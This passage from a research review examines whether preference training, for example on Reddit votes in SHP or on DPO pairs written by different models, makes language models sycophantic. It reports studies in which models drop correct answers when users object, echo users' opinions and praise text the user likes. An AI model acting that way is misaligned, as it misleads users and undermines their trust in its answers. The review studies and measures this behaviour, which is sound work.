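Yang and colleagues also seem to have published the only measurement of sycophancy in SHP's own pairs. They recorded each model's internal activity when it chose the answer that matched a user's opinion and when it chose the other answer, and took the average difference as a "sycophancy direction". They then ran the models on 1,000 SHP pairs in which the winning comment scored at least twice as high as the losing one, and measured how far each comment moved the models' activity in that direction.

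The preferred comment scored higher in 52.0 to 52.6 percent of pairs, depending on the model. With fewer than 1,000 pairs, shares that close to half could be due to chance. The average difference was reliably above zero, but it was only a quarter to a half as large as in the preference data the models' developers used.

| Model | Preferred minus rejected, SHP | Preferred minus rejected, developers' own data |
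|---|---|---|
| SmolLM3 3B | +0.006 | +0.025 |
| OLMo 3 7B | +0.010 | +0.020 |
| Tülu 3 8B | +0.007 | +0.021 |

This suggests that SHP's labels contain little sycophancy toward the asker. It is much weaker evidence about tailoring, because Yang and colleagues derived the direction from agreement with an individual user. A comment that contradicts the asker but delights the forum would count as the opposite of sycophantic on this measure.

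The direction may not measure sycophancy cleanly either. OLMo 3's highest-scoring dataset consists of school math problems about invented people. Yang and colleagues observe that high-scoring texts tend to include named characters and cheerful words such as "glad" and "fun". Reddit comments could score low just because they are drier.

*Locating Sycophancy Across Training Stages in Open Language Models* (2026) partly supports this account. It covers 13 released models from five families and separates two behaviors. Every base model already deferred to a claim in the prompt, and ranked sources by reliability in the same order as its later versions did. But base models mostly did not drop an answer when the user objected, while every model did after further training. Yang and colleagues found high rates of dropped answers in base models too, so the result seems to depend on how researchers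 stage the objection.

### Sycophancy from pairs that look neutral

*Sycophantic Agreement Transfers with Neutral Data via Contrastive Preference Optimization* (Blank, Ying and colleagues, 2026) reached a different conclusion about one of the same models. The researchers asked factual multiple-choice questions, objected when the model answered correctly, and counted how often it changed its answer. For OLMo 3, the rate rose from 12 percent after supervised fine-tuning to 32 percent after DPO.

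Yang and colleagues found a rise of only 3.3 points, and the difference between the two results probably comes from the tests. Blank and colleagues mostly used short objections such as "Are you sure?" or "I think you are wrong", with no supporting argument. Yang and colleagues also used detailed rebuttals with invented citations, which persuaded the model most of the time even before DPO and so left less room for an increase.

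The increase didn't come from examples of sycophancy, and the labels, taken at face value, discouraged it. Blank and colleagues used a language model to check the pairs and found agreement with the user in 5.9 percent of preferred responses and 6.4 percent of rejected ones. When only one response in a pair endorsed a user's false premise, it was preferred 10.6 percent of the time.

OLMo 3 seems to have learned to give in to objections because of which models wrote the responses in its preference data. In about half of that data, Qwen3-32B wrote every preferred response and the much smaller Qwen3-0.6B wrote every rejected one. The larger model was 22.5 times as likely as the smaller one to give in to an objection. DPO taught OLMo 3 to be more like the larger model and less like the smaller one, including in its habit of giving in, which the responses themselves didn't display.

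Swapping the labels confirmed that the direction of the preference mattered. Training on these pairs alone gave a sycophancy rate of 35 percent, but marking the tiny model's responses as preferred gave a rate of 0.6 percent, well below the starting point. Across 15 pairings of writers, the log ratio of the two writers' sycophancy rates explained 76 percent of the variation in the trained models. Six methods related to DPO had the same effect, while imitating the preferred responses had less than half the effect.

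Blank and colleagues removed the 60,000 pairs that seemed most responsible for the sycophancy, but it remained. It seems to have been spread thinly over the whole dataset.

The mechanism could in principle work with human comments. If every preferred response came from writer C and every rejected one from writer R, the reward that best fits the labels would be ln(p_C(y) / p_R(y)), where p_C(y) and p_R(y) are each writer's probability of producing the text y. On a forum, C would stand for the people whose comments win and R for those whose comments lose. Suppose regular members of a progressive forum win most comparisons, even on questions about cooking, because they know the forum's style. A model trained to sound more like them might also pick up their views on the minimum wage, even if no pair in its training data mentioned wages.

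This is less likely with SHP than in Blank and colleagues' experiment, because thousands of people wrote SHP's comments and the same person can win one comparison and lose the next. Mixing the writers weakened the effect even among language models. When the OLMo 3 pairs came from a pool of 23 models, with GPT-4.1 picking the winners, training on them produced less than half the increase. Tülu 3's developers also used a mixed pool, and the model's rate fell slightly after DPO.

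A language model may also learn less from human writing than from another language model's writing. Nobody seems to have tested this with forum comments. ComPO trained models with DPO on Reddit votes, but its evaluation predicted upvotes and didn't test whether the models gave in to objections or changed their views on unrelated subjects.

If the effect does occur on forums, a developer would have to check whether the people who tend to win hold different beliefs from the people who tend to lose. They wouldn't find it by reading the pairs for biased opinions.

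### Deference as ordinary updating

Some deference may have little to do with approval. Shapira, Cheng and Orgad (2026), in *Is Sycophancy a Form of In-Context Updating?*, argue that models often adopt a user's false claim for the same reason that they adopt any new information in a prompt. (Itai Shapira is also the lead author of *How RLHF Amplifies Sycophancy*.)

One study tested two versions of GPT-5.6 (Terra and Luna) and two Claude models (Opus 5 and Sonnet 5) on questions each model could answer correctly. It then added a claim that supported a wrong answer and varied the source of the claim. The models followed experts, reference works and lookup tools more often than the user. They also followed a source more often when the prompt gave it a better track record. When the user and a more trustworthy source backed different wrong answers, models that changed their answer usually sided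 with the source.

To test for flattery more directly, the researchers told a model either that the user would see its answer or that only an independent grader would. The user's false claim had about the same effect in both cases, which counts against the idea that models agree to please the user. But the researchers always told the model that its score depended only on factual accuracy, which may have discouraged flattery even when the user would see the answer.

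Models that adopted users' positions less often also adopted trustworthy sources' positions less often. Opus 5 adopted the user's position in 21 percent of cases and a trustworthy source's position in 27 percent. For Sonnet 5, the figures were 78 and 98 percent. In half of these cases, the model's first answer was wrong and the new claim was correct, so keeping the first answer was often a mistake. Telling models to be less sycophantic made them adopt both users' and sources' positions less often. Disabling a small set of internal weights that supported sycophancy in open models also made those models worse at accepting corrections from reliable sources.

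Updating on users' claims doesn't fully explain why models follow them, since models followed an unsupported claim more often when it came from the user than when it came from a neutral third party. The updating argument also concerns only what a finished model does with a claim, so preference training may still have taught the model to give users' claims too much weight.

The argument suggests that tests for audience-tailoring should also rule out updating on evidence. If a prompt includes several replies from a forum whose members all say that a higher minimum wage is harmless, a model might treat them as testimony and move toward their view without having learned to please the forum. If the prompt says only that the question came from a progressive forum, it provides no evidence about wages, so a change in a factual answer would be harder to defend as updating. Shapira, Cheng and Orgad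 tested experts, tools and individual users, but not communities.

### Anthropic's early assistants

In *A General Language Assistant as a Laboratory for Alignment*, Anthropic's researchers trained preference models in three stages. The models learned first from ordinary text. They then learned from Reddit and Stack Exchange votes, along with 1.4 million pairs from Wikipedia in which editors had reverted suspected vandalism. Finally, they learned from a smaller set of preferences.

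About 70 percent of the pairs in that stage came from Stack Exchange and 13 percent from Reddit. The researchers selected around 50 subreddits for quality, none of them devoted to politics. Four are also in SHP: r/changemyview, r/explainlikeimfive, r/askscience and r/AskHistorians. The input included the post and any earlier comments in the thread, which could reveal the community, but not the subreddit's name.

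The researchers found that the model often had to unlearn a ranking learned from votes when it moved on to a new task. They had more success when they turned each pair into separate judgments of a good text and a bad one. This suggests that later training can override some of what a model learns from votes, though a preference might remain if the new data doesn't contradict it.

Anthropic used the same method for its first assistants trained with RLHF. According to *Training a Helpful and Harmless Assistant with Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (2022), all of that project's preference models went through the same middle stage before training on human feedback.

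Later in 2022, Perez and colleagues devised a test to measure how often Anthropic's models repeat a user's opinions, and found that the models echoed users' stated views. Yang and colleagues later used the same test. Shapira and colleagues cite the 2022 study as evidence that this tendency grows with a model's size.

The assistant that Sharma and colleagues tested very probably came from the line that used votes. They identify it as a helpful-only model with 52 billion parameters, trained by reinforcement learning against a preference model of the same size. That preference model had learned partly from HH-RLHF, the human feedback collected for the 2022 assistant. The size, developer and data all match that line, although Sharma and colleagues don't mention the training stage that used votes.

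During reinforcement learning, this assistant became more likely to change its answers to suit the user and to praise a text more when the user said they liked it. Its tendency to repeat a user's mistakes showed no clear trend.

None of this shows that Reddit or Stack Exchange data was responsible. The preference model was also trained on HH-RLHF, where raters tended to favor responses that agreed with the user. On Yang and colleagues' version of the opinion test, models trained on preference data without community votes still matched the user's opinion about 82 to 92 percent of the time.

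To isolate the effect of the votes, researchers would need to compare two assistants that differ only in whether their preference models had the middle stage. Anthropic's researchers trained preference models with no middle stage, with Reddit alone, with Stack Exchange alone and with the full mixture. They compared how accurately these models judged summaries, sentence endings and ethical questions, but didn't report how they scored answers that agreed with a user or a community.
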